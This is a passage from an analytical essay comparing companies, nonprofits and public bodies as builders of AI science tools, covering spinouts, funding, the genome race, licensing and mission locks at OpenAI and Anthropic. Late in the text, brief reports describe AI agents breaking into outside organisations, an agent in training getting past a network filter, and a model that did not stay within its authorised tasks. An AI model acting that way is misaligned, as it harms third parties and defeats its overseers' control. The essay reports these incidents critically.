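With Coordinal's SAFE, nobody had to set a price for the company until it next sold shares. In a transfer from a company to a charity, the charity risks paying the company's shareholders too much. EvolutionaryScale's law firm, Gunderson, described the company's sale as a "strategic transaction", and without a published price outsiders cannot tell how well the shareholders did.

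Self-dealing means using control of a nonprofit for one's own gain. Ought faced this risk mainly when it made the sale, which directors outside the new company approved. FutureHouse faces it for as long as the same people run both organisations. If its scientists discover a better way to generate hypotheses, FutureHouse's mission may favour publishing immediately, while Edison would gain from a few months' head start. The founders promised strict controls but did not describe them. A convincing arrangement would give such decisions to FutureHouse directors who own no Edison shares and have their own lawyers.

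Control of later versions is the easiest issue to overlook because those versions do not exist at the time of a spinout. A nonprofit that sells its intellectual property outright usually has no claim on what the company builds next, apart from any rights its shares carry. Elicit's research agent, for example, appeared about three years after Ought's sale. Kosmos may come to depend on drug-company data that FutureHouse has no right to see. If so, even a right to copy the software would not give the nonprofit an equally good tool.

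A nonprofit can keep more control by licensing its software to the company than by selling it. The licence can require the company to share improvements with the nonprofit, forbid certain uses, or end if the company removes an agreed safeguard. Investors dislike such terms because the company could lose the right to its own product, so a nonprofit that insists on them may get less money or no deal. But the nonprofit has to ask for them before it signs, because once the company owns the software and investors have paid for their shares, any new restriction needs the company's consent.

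## Which form builds and spreads tools faster

Speed can mean how soon a tool exists, how soon many researchers can use it, or how soon others can build on it. Suppose a company finishes a tool in two years and sells it to 500 scientists, while a nonprofit takes three years and gives a similar tool to 5,000. Five years after both started, the company's tool has provided 1,500 scientist-years of use and the nonprofit's has provided 10,000. In this example, the company's tool would have provided more use by then only if the nonprofit had taken more than about four years and eight months to finish. If outsiders may also modify the nonprofit's tool, each version they make adds to its lead.

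### How much money each kind of maker has

Investment in automated science has grown very quickly. CuspAI, which uses AI to design materials, raised $30 million in June 2024, and a founder told Fortune (2025) that this was then the largest first round for an AI start-up in materials science. Fifteen months later Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers to automate laboratory science, raised ten times as much, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025).

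Lila Sciences, which combines its own AI models with robotic laboratories, has announced the most funding. It started with $200 million and added $235 million in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). A month later, Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) reported a total of $550 million.

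Reports from 2026 describe much larger rounds, but the companies have not confirmed them. Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). Gentic.news reports a next round of at least $500 million for Periodic, while Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists $750 million. CuspAI was seeking $400 million, according to Deutscher's *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* (2026).

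| Maker or programme | Form | Announced | Reported or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences | Company | $550 million | About $2 billion |
| Periodic Labs | Company | $300 million | $500–750 million |
| Warp Sciences | Company | $215 million | – |
| CuspAI | Company | $130 million | $400 million |
| Resolution | Nonprofit | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | – |
| Ai2 | Nonprofit | $152 million for open science models | – |
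| Genesis Mission | Public | More than $5 billion, partly unapproved | – |
| UK AI for Science strategy | Public | Up to £137 million | – |
| RAISE | Public | €107 million | €600 million for computing access |

The four companies have announced about $1.2 billion in funding, nearly four times as much as the two nonprofits. If every reported round closes, the companies will have at least thirteen times as much. The Genesis Mission's nominal funding is even larger, but many agencies share it. The table includes only prominent makers, so it doesn't show total funding for any type of organization.

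A bigger budget matters most for tools that need equipment. Lila owns its robotic laboratories and was building a 200,000-square-foot one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to *Lila Sciences*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. A literature assistant such as Munin doesn't need a laboratory.

With more money, it is also easier to run more experiments at once than to make each one faster. Suppose a robotic laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a week, and its AI needs 20 week-long rounds of results to learn how to make a better alloy. Ten such laboratories could test ten times as many alloys in each round, but the work would still take 20 weeks unless the AI needed fewer rounds when each one was larger.

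Company budgets also leave out earlier work that the public or donors paid for. Radical AI, a New York company, says its automated laboratory can make and analyse more than 25 alloys a day. Its chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, had been a principal investigator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's autonomous laboratory, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) notes in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*. Radical AI raised $55 million in July 2025, but that figure does not include what it would have cost to develop his expertise from scratch. Edison Scientific, with its $70 million, also began with tools that FutureHouse's donors had funded.

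### How soon researchers get access

A well-funded maker may still serve few scientists. Sacra describes two services from Lila, one that lets a customer's research team use Lila's AI and robots on demand, and another in which Lila runs the whole search for a new molecule or material. Both are aimed at large organisations whose experiments are slow and expensive, such as drug, chemical and energy companies. A university laboratory with a smaller budget may wait years for an affordable version.

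FutureHouse, a nonprofit, opened its tools to the public about 18 months after it was founded. The Genesis platform was still open only to its first grant teams 11 months after the executive order. A public institution that wants everyone to use its tool may still keep them waiting while it approves accounts, buys computing power and settles security rules.

Access to software can grow much faster than access to robotic laboratories. If a literature assistant's users double, its maker can usually rent more computing within days. A robotic laboratory facing the same growth in demand has to find a building, buy instruments and train staff, or else ration time on the instruments it has. Investors' money therefore helps widen access to robotic laboratories as well as build them, provided the new capacity does not all go to the customers who pay most.

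### The race for the human genome

The older race to sequence the human genome offers better evidence about speed. Between 1998 and 2003, a public project and a company both tried to read the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. The result was a dataset rather than a program, but thousands of other researchers wanted to build on it, and the two sides released their work on very different terms.

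The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter formed a company, Celera, to sequence the genome within three years. The public project then brought its target forward to 2003 and promised an earlier draft. Williams (2010) notes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that many observers attribute this acceleration to Celera. The two sides published drafts together in February 2001. Celera's sequencing stopped there, with gaps remaining, while the public project continued and declared the genome complete in April 2003.

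The public project only began sequencing on a large scale in mid-1999, the year Celera began, so comparing its eleven years with Celera's two makes Celera look faster than it was. Its earlier work included mapping the genome and sequencing genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease.

Both sides used shotgun sequencing, in which a laboratory breaks DNA into random short pieces, reads each piece, and has a computer fit the overlapping pieces together. The public project first divided the genome into large sections, worked out where they belonged, and then applied the method to each section. Celera applied it to the whole genome at once. This saved the work of mapping but made the pieces much harder to fit together, because human DNA contains many long, nearly identical stretches.

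Celera assembled its genome sequence with help from the public project, which posted its data online for anyone to download. In its 2001 paper in *Science*, Celera reported that it had cut the public sequence into short pieces and combined them with its own. Celera's own readings covered the genome about five times over, and the public data added the equivalent of nearly three more. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's draft therefore did not show that its method worked independently, which Celera's scientists disputed. The public project could not copy Celera's data into its own open database because Celera's terms forbade redistribution.

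| | Human Genome Project | Celera, 2001–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Online within 24 hours of sequencing | Through its website or on a free DVD, to users who accepted its terms |
| **Academic use** | Free | Free for non-commercial research; $7,500–15,000 per laboratory for database access |
| **Commercial use** | Free | $5–15 million a year for a drug company's database access, plus a negotiated licence for any product |
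| **Redistribution** | Allowed | Forbidden |

The 24-hour rule dates from 1996, when the heads of the largest public laboratories met in Bermuda. Before then, US policy had allowed six months to release data. A laboratory that ignored the new rule could expect its next grant application to suffer. Public money alone had therefore not been enough to get data released immediately, and funders needed a specific rule they could enforce.

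Celera's customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said that drug companies signed up anyway because "they didn't want to wait for it." For a company with a drug in development, getting the data up to two years sooner was worth millions of dollars a year. Companies should be good at giving their richest customers faster access, as Celera did.

### What Celera's licence cost later research

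The economist Heidi Williams studied what happened to the genes afterwards in a 2013 *Journal of Political Economy* paper. Celera sequenced 1,682 genes first, about 6% of the total, and held them under its licence until the public project sequenced them again. The public project resequenced 1,047 in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003.

Williams compared Celera's genes with others whose sequences had been public since 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

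The difference could also have arisen because the public project targeted medically important genes first, leaving less promising ones for Celera. When Williams adjusted for this using the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, the shortfall in research and tests fell to roughly 20–30%.

She then followed the same genes over time. The number of papers on a gene rose in the first year after the licence ended and stayed higher. The genes that became public in 2002 had looked no more promising beforehand than those that became public in 2003. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but the extra year of restriction left knowledge about the later genes about a year behind, and researchers had not closed the gap by 2009.

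The size of the effect is uncertain. In the comparison over time, the licence reduced the number of papers published each year by about 45%, but the chance that a gene had a known link to a trait by only about 22%. Celera was also applying for patents, most of which it never received, so some researchers may have avoided its genes because they feared patents, not because of the licence. Nevertheless, a study of genetically engineered mice, which Williams cites, found a similar effect. When DuPont's restrictions on certain mice ended, citations of papers on those mice rose by 20–40% compared with papers on other mice.

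The fall is surprising because academics could use Celera's data for free. But a researcher who hoped to sell a test later would still have needed a licence, and the negotiation could fail even if both sides stood to gain.

Suppose a test would bring in $10 million and cost either $2 million or $6 million to develop. The developer knows which, but Celera knows only that there is a 60% chance of the lower cost. If Celera asks for $4 million, the developer accepts at either cost. If it asks for $8 million, the developer accepts only at the lower cost, but Celera's expected income is higher, at 0.6 × $8 million = $4.8 million. Celera therefore asks for $8 million, and if the test costs $6 million, nobody develops it, although it would have brought in $4 million more than it cost. If the developer invests before negotiating, Celera can demand even more because the money is already spent.

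Williams's result compares what happened to Celera's genes with what would have happened if the same genes had been public from 2001. It does not show that research would have gone faster without Celera. If Celera had not sequenced those genes, nobody would have had the sequences until the public project reached them, which might have taken longer without a competitor. Williams notes that the benefits of faster sequencing could have outweighed the harm from the licence.

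In 2001, the government could have paid Celera a lump sum for its gene data and released it at once. Such a buyout might have rewarded the company and given other researchers the data, but it is hard to set a price before anyone knows what the data is worth. The Department of Energy avoids part of this problem with Genesis-Science-1 by choosing a company to build a model that will have open weights from the start.

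The lesson from Celera applies most directly to datasets and model weights, which others can improve or turn into new products. If weights are released only for academic use, for example, a start-up may be discouraged from improving them because it does not know what a commercial licence will cost. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, raises the same problem. The effect should be smaller for a subscription to a literature assistant, if users own the answers and can switch to a competitor.

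These costs come from the terms of access, which organisations of any form can choose. A company can release open weights, and a university can patent what it discovers with public money. Nonprofits and public institutions have an advantage here only when they choose open terms or their funders require them to.

### The most advanced research automation is inside AI companies

The leading AI developers use their own models to automate AI research. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities and direct the work. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. Over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention,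 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's measure, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic (2026) reports that this share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any bias in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect the result. The two companies' measures cannot be compared directly because one describes tasks a system can do and the other describes a share of the company's work.

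An independent test gave less impressive results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results. They could do this in unusual detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

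The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other scored 1. The agents proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

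Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its usual software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. The study covers only two papers, and its graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. The results are compatible with OpenAI's claim, because a system can be good at well-defined tasks and bad at deciding what would answer an open question. OpenAI's announcement also came later, when newer models were available. AI developers seem to have automated much of the engineering in research, but independent evidence on the harder judgements is limited and mostly negative.

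### Outside toolmakers depend on the same models

Most other toolmakers cannot train a model of this quality, so they pay to use an AI developer's model. When a user asks a question, the tool sends each step to the developer's servers and combines the replies. Kirgis and colleagues worked this way, and their budget shows that a small research group can afford it for a single project. But these toolmakers have to wait for the developer to release a model, while the developer's own researchers can use it earlier. The developer can also change the price, limit how much toolmakers use the model, or withdraw it.

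This dependence affects every organisational form. A company, a nonprofit and a national laboratory can all upgrade to the same rented model on the day it is released. Governments can sometimes get better terms, such as the priority access that Google DeepMind promised British scientists. A toolmaker that uses open weights can keep its copy indefinitely, but it falls behind if the best open model is weaker than the best closed one.

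A new general model can also remove the need for a specialised tool. Munin's software raised the language model's accuracy from 39% to 87%, correcting about 79% of its errors. Suppose a later model gets 80% right by itself and the software still corrects 79% of its errors. The full system would then score about 96%, but the software would add only 16 percentage points instead of 48. Fewer researchers would pay for a separate tool, even though the full system had become more accurate.

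A toolmaker is safer if it has data that general models were not trained on. Warp Sciences, another company in this market, makes and tests the hundreds or thousands of variations on a promising molecule that drug developers need. It plans to record its chemists with cameras and pressure-sensing gloves and train its own models on the recordings, according to *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its founder, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science unit until April 2026, says the most advanced models have not yet transformed this field as they have software engineering and mathematics, because it depends more on experiments and "the models need to see that data."

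In *Investing in Periodic Labs* (September 2025), the investor Anjney Midha made a similar argument, calling AI models "terrible" at physics and chemistry. Both men have money at stake in the claim, and Midha's assessment is more than a year old. Their reasoning is plausible, since a general model cannot learn from measurements that nobody has made. But a specialised laboratory that makes those measurements keeps its lead only until an AI developer buys similar data or builds its own laboratory.

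### What a fair comparison would need

Companies are probably faster at building tools that need a lot of capital, such as robotic laboratories and the general models that most other tools depend on, but there is no good evidence that they are faster at building literature assistants and other cheap software. Once a tool exists, its price and capacity determine how soon many researchers can use it, and its licence strongly affects how soon they can build on it. Nonprofits and public institutions have less to lose from low prices and open licences, but the Genesis platform shows that a public programme can still be slow to give people access.

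A fair test would compare a company, a nonprofit and a public institution that started similar tools at about the same time, with similar budgets and access to the same models. It would record when each had a working version, how many researchers used it a year or two later, and how much others had built on it. The genome race comes closest, but Celera used the public project's data and the public project changed its plans after Celera appeared, so the results don't show what either would have achieved alone. A more practical study would apply Williams's method to an AI tool whose maker later relaxed its licence, comparing follow-on research before and after the change.

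## Whether a stated mission withstands investors and customers

Pressure from investors and customers can change which problems a toolmaker's product helps to solve, when it releases new versions, and whether it turns away paying customers. Some founders try to protect these decisions with a mission lock, a legal device meant to stop owners or managers from dropping an organisation's stated purpose. The most closely studied locks are those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies mainly sell general models, but many research tools run on them.

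### Which problems get attention

Cancer research offers good evidence on the choice of problems. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) tested whether companies avoid projects that take a long time to produce returns. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that it helps patients live longer, which is quick if most patients die within a few years and slow if most survive for a decade. A company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had not.

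Patents increase the difference. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file when they discover a drug, well before they can sell it. If each trial had begun on the day of filing, the shorter one would have left 17 years of protected sales and the longer one only two.

Budish and colleagues counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 were open to patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 10% of whom survived for five years, while about 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom survived that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

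Budish and colleagues made two further comparisons to test whether early cancers might simply offer fewer scientific opportunities. In leukaemia and lymphoma trials, regulators often accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence, so a trial need not wait for deaths. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Across all cancers, each 10-percentage-point rise in five-year survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and with a further 4.4% fall in privately funded ones. Public funders therefore also preferred quick results, but less strongly than private funders. In a Medical Xpress report on the study (2015), Williams said the finding did not mean that companies were doing anything wrong, given their incentives.

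The study cannot separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatience. The patent effect barely applies to a literature assistant, which a company can start selling within months. Impatience may still matter for tools that need years of work before anyone will pay for them. One of Coordinal's founders came to think a company was a poor place for the hardest parts of his project.

A toolmaker's product may also come to reflect its customers' priorities. If drug companies run mostly late-stage cancer trials and provide most of the revenue, the tool will improve fastest for that work, even if nobody at the toolmaker chose to favour it. Edison's deals with Incyte and Pfizer make this plausible, but they are too recent to show it.

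In blood cancer, companies did more long-term work when a trustworthy early measure let them prove its value sooner. Independent tests of how often literature assistants miss relevant papers could encourage long-term work on those tools in the same way, unless companies found ways to raise their scores without improving the tools.

### Who can enforce a company's public benefit

Almost nobody is both able and willing to enforce the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Weiss gives several reasons in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2026). Only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the duty, so people harmed by a dual-use tool cannot. A court must also accept a decision by informed directors who have no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

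The shareholders who could sue have little reason to, because they profit when a company neglects the public to earn more. Venture investors also avoid suing founders because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. Weiss cites a 2025 letter in which critics of OpenAI reported that no shareholder was known to have brought such a case in Delaware. The *Drakes Landing* case of 2026 concerned a different duty, to seek the best price when selling a company.

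Founders often choose to form a public benefit corporation to protect careful directors from shareholders who want more profit. Weiss thinks the fear of such shareholders is exaggerated. Directors of an ordinary company can defend a safeguard as good for long-term profits, because accidents lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Courts rarely overrule these decisions.

He argues that contracts can do more than the PBC form. Even an ordinary company can give an outsider a veto over particular decisions. For example, a toolmaker's charter could require a biosecurity panel's consent before managers remove a filter. The panel would need to prove only that it had not consented, rather than that the directors had balanced their duties badly. Investors may demand a lower share price for accepting the veto, and Delaware courts have not settled how far such arrangements can go.

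### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI has had three legal structures.

| Period | Structure | Who appoints the directors? | Limit on investors' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2015–2019** | Nonprofit laboratory | The nonprofit's board | No investors |
| **2019–2025** | Nonprofit in control of a "capped-profit" company | The nonprofit's board | 100 times the investment in the first round, reportedly less for later investors |
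| **Since October 2025** | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, in control of a PBC | The foundation appoints the PBC's board | Apparently none; OpenAI says all holders own ordinary stock |

OpenAI began with $1 billion in pledged donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions more for computing and staff, and that only investors would provide the money. They adopted a capped-profit structure, under which any return above an investor's cap was to go to the nonprofit.

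In late 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control in exchange for shares in a public benefit corporation. Investors had pressed for a simpler structure, and Reuters reported that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI removing its cap on investor returns within two years. Former employees, AI researchers and three Nobel laureates were among those who asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October both attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead.

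California and Delaware attached conditions on OpenAI. Under the agreement with California, OpenAI's foundation appoints the entire board of its public benefit corporation (PBC), and the state's attorney general keeps oversight. The Delaware attorney general's announcement adds that, on safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and had a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors did not also sit on the PBC's board.

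These conditions are stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, and public officials with no shares in OpenAI can enforce them. But a committee has to be willing to use its veto, and its members may hesitate to overrule the company while most of their colleagues sit on both boards.

The restructuring also changed the foundation's purpose. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg compare it to the foundations that control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Those companies compete for profit, and the foundations spend their share on good causes. OpenAI's foundation has announced $25 billion for health, disease research and protection against AI risks. The more good it can do with the money, the more easily directors can defend a profitable contract as part of the mission.

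Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts his claim at $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding two days later. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop there, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, so neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The competition claims continued, and the judge appointed a mediator in July. Musk planned to appeal but had not filed by mid-August.

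Donors still do not know how far a nonprofit may go in turning their gifts into a business. Usually only a charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its purpose. This weakens Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that nonprofit status serves as a commitment, because the argument holds only if the founder cannot later collect the profits.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

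Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that holds a special class of shares. These shares carry almost no claim on profits, but they let the trust elect a growing number of directors, eventually three of five. The trust is designed to have five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. It also has rights over certain actions that would significantly alter the company.

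The trust has one clear advantage over OpenAI's foundation. It earns nothing from Anthropic's growth, so its trustees cannot justify a risky product by pointing to the charitable work the product would fund.

But it is unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue, but this one serves a purpose instead of particular people. Its designers say that Anthropic can sue the trustees, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds this odd because shareholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but have little reason to sue trustees who allow an unsafe and profitable product. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

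Studies of foundation-owned companies in Europe suggest that foundation control works best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. The trustees' one-year terms make that less likely. By early 2025, two of the first five trustees had left and nobody had replaced them.

### Control on paper and in practice

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control in November 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing, offered jobs to Altman and the staff. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and some investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. Five days after dismissing Altman, the board took him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

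*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people, because it weakened ordinary shareholders but gave large financial stakes to "superstakeholders", the staff and Microsoft, without whom it could not operate. Salaried employees usually prefer a cautious company because they lose their jobs if it fails, but OpenAI's staff had shares that were rising fast and could easily find work elsewhere. A sale of employees' shares in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. The article acknowledges that its explanation of why the staff rebelled is speculative, and they may simply have thought that the board had treated Altman unfairly.

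Weiss shows that even a board that cares only about the public may give in. Suppose a toolmaker has nearly run out of money, and its only investor won't pay unless it releases its product now, without a safety feature. The feature would raise the product's net benefit to society by 10 units, but the benefit is zero if the toolmaker closes.

| Net benefit without the feature | With the feature | Board's choice if free | Board's choice under pressure | Loss to society |
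|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the board gives up the feature because a flawed product is still better for society than none, so the threat works best against the most useful tools. But the example leaves out what the investor would lose if the toolmaker closed. An investor with a lot at stake may be bluffing, and a board known to prefer closure would receive fewer threats. The threat also fails if someone else will pay. A literature assistant with modest costs and steady subscriptions can therefore defend its mission more easily than an AI developer that must keep raising billions.

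Profit caps, which are meant to make investors less greedy, can also turn them against safeguards. In another of Weiss's examples, two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million because of its cost. An uncapped shareholder gains $2.5 million on average. If the other shareholder's payout is capped at $50 million, she gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5 million if it falls. She therefore loses $2.5 million on average and may vote against the feature. The same cap would also turn her against a reckless gamble, so its effect depends on the decision the company faces.

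A cap on returns has little effect on an investor who wants something other than dividends. Microsoft, for example, also gained early access to OpenAI's technology and a large customer for its computing services.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers paying staff more shares if the company meets safety targets. But someone has to measure safety, and serious harm may appear long after a typical three-year award has paid out. Another option is a loan that the company doesn't have to repay if it keeps to its mission. A philanthropist could lend a toolmaker $5 million and cancel the debt if independent testers find after five years that the toolmaker's filter still works. Dropping the filter would cost the shareholders money. The article's main doubt is whether enough lenders would accept such terms. This is a serious obstacle for an AI developer but may not be for a small toolmaker,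 which might need only one lender.

### What a stock market listing would change

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still planning to list their shares. Listing may expose a company with a social mission to what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because the bidder plans to remove costly safeguards. A small shareholder who values the safeguards knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she sells. Managers who fear such a bid may remove the safeguards first.

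OpenAI is well protected against a takeover because a bidder could buy every share on the market and still not appoint the board. Anthropic is less protected because a bidder with enough shares might use the supermajority rule to change the trust, unless the founders or other holders refused to sell.

A listing could also make some threats less effective. A listed company can raise money from thousands of investors, so it depends less on any one of them. Employees could sell their shares more easily, and those who had sold would lose less from a decision that hurt the price. But the remaining shareholders would see within hours how much each delay lowered the share price. Budish and colleagues cite Shai Bernstein's finding that listed companies pursue lower-quality research than private ones.

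The PBC duty would become easier to enforce if the company listed its shares. Shareholders of a private PBC need 2% of its shares to sue, which would be worth $20 billion at the $1 trillion valuation that Eldar and Ørberg mention for OpenAI. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders of a listed PBC need only $2 million worth of shares if that is less than 2%. A charity or a group of worried researchers could afford that, although the court would still defer to the directors. A listed company also risks lawsuits from many more investors if it misleads them about how it weighs safety against profit.

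### Four decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

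Neither the trust nor the PBC form prevented this. The pledge was company policy that the leaders could change, and no outsider had a right to enforce it. The leaders had a reasonable argument, since a pause by a company that is behind may only leave the field to less careful rivals. But Apollo Research warned about this reasoning, in which each step towards profit seems to serve the mission. The best explanation for the decision is that the leaders were responding to competition, as the legal form allowed.

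By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later in the year. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company imposed a two-week pause on training its latest models for deployment and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past a network filter, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

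All of these pauses followed incidents that had already harmed outsiders or shown that the companies' controls did not work, so liability and publicity explain them best. An ordinary company whose software had broken into other organisations' systems would also want to stop before it happened again. Leadership probably affected how long and how broad the pauses were. The legal forms may still have helped, because both companies are PBCs with outside bodies that choose directors. A pause that cost a lot of money and followed no incident would be much better evidence that a mission lock works.

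OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up revenue before the model had harmed any customer. If the foundation's safety committee insisted on this, the attorneys general's conditions were a large part of the reason. But the simplest explanation is liability, since a new incident so soon after the others would have been very expensive. Managers also had other good commercial reasons to shelve the model, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

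Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company could refuse a powerful customer. Anthropic would not give up its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Eldar and Ørberg think its legal structure helps explain why. OpenAI's directors can present a controversial contract as a way to fund charitable work, but Anthropic's directors cannot easily do so because its trust has no charitable programme. Even so, OpenAI also negotiated with the Pentagon over safety limits. Anthropic's shareholders did not use their supermajority to overrule its board.

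The structure made it easier to refuse, but it also allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause in the same period, so it cannot explain by itself why the company kept one commitment and abandoned the other. The leaders' own convictions are a better explanation. Weiss would add that founders have power that no charter gives them when investors and staff are afraid to lose them. Publicity may have helped too, because a public refusal can attract employees and customers who share the company's view. If leadership was decisive, a toolmaker that buys Anthropic's models cannot be sure that the same limits will remain under a new chief executive.

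### Pressure from donors and governments

Nonprofits and public institutions face similar pressure from the people who fund them.

| Decision | Investors and customers | Donors | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which problems does the tool serve?** | Those of people who can pay, preferably soon | Those the main donor cares about | Those the current administration favours |
| **When does the maker release it?** | Early, unless an accident would cost more than a delay | When the next grant depends on results | When officials approve it, or when ministers want something to announce |
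| **Whom can the maker refuse?** | Any customer whose money it can do without | Almost any user, but rarely its main donor | Most outside users, but rarely another part of the government |

A donor has one less reason to skip a safeguard because it gains no money from an early release. But a nonprofit with one main donor is in much the same position as the toolmaker in Weiss's example. If Coefficient Giving disliked Resolution's conclusions, it could decline to renew its grant, and Resolution's leaders might soften their criticism to keep the organisation running. There are no reports of Coefficient doing this, but nonprofit status would not prevent it.

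The effects of political pressure are better documented. For example, ARPA became less interested in Engelbart's work after the Mansfield Amendment. Voters can eventually replace a government that misdirects a tool, a power users don't have over a donor. But an election may come too late for a research group that loses its funding this year.

Funders can reduce this pressure by committing money for many years. An endowment large enough to cover a toolmaker's costs would let its board ignore almost any threat to withhold money. But the board could also ignore evidence that researchers had stopped using the tool, so the donor would need to require independent reviews of the tool's use and safeguards, and publish the results.

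## What each form keeps secret and what that costs

An independent reviewer can judge only what a toolmaker lets her see, and every kind of maker withholds something. A maker may keep a tool, method or result secret to protect its revenue, the public or the state. Each purpose calls for excluding different people and ending the secrecy at a different time, so whom a maker excludes and for how long give some evidence of its purpose.

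| What the secrecy protects | Whom it should exclude | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
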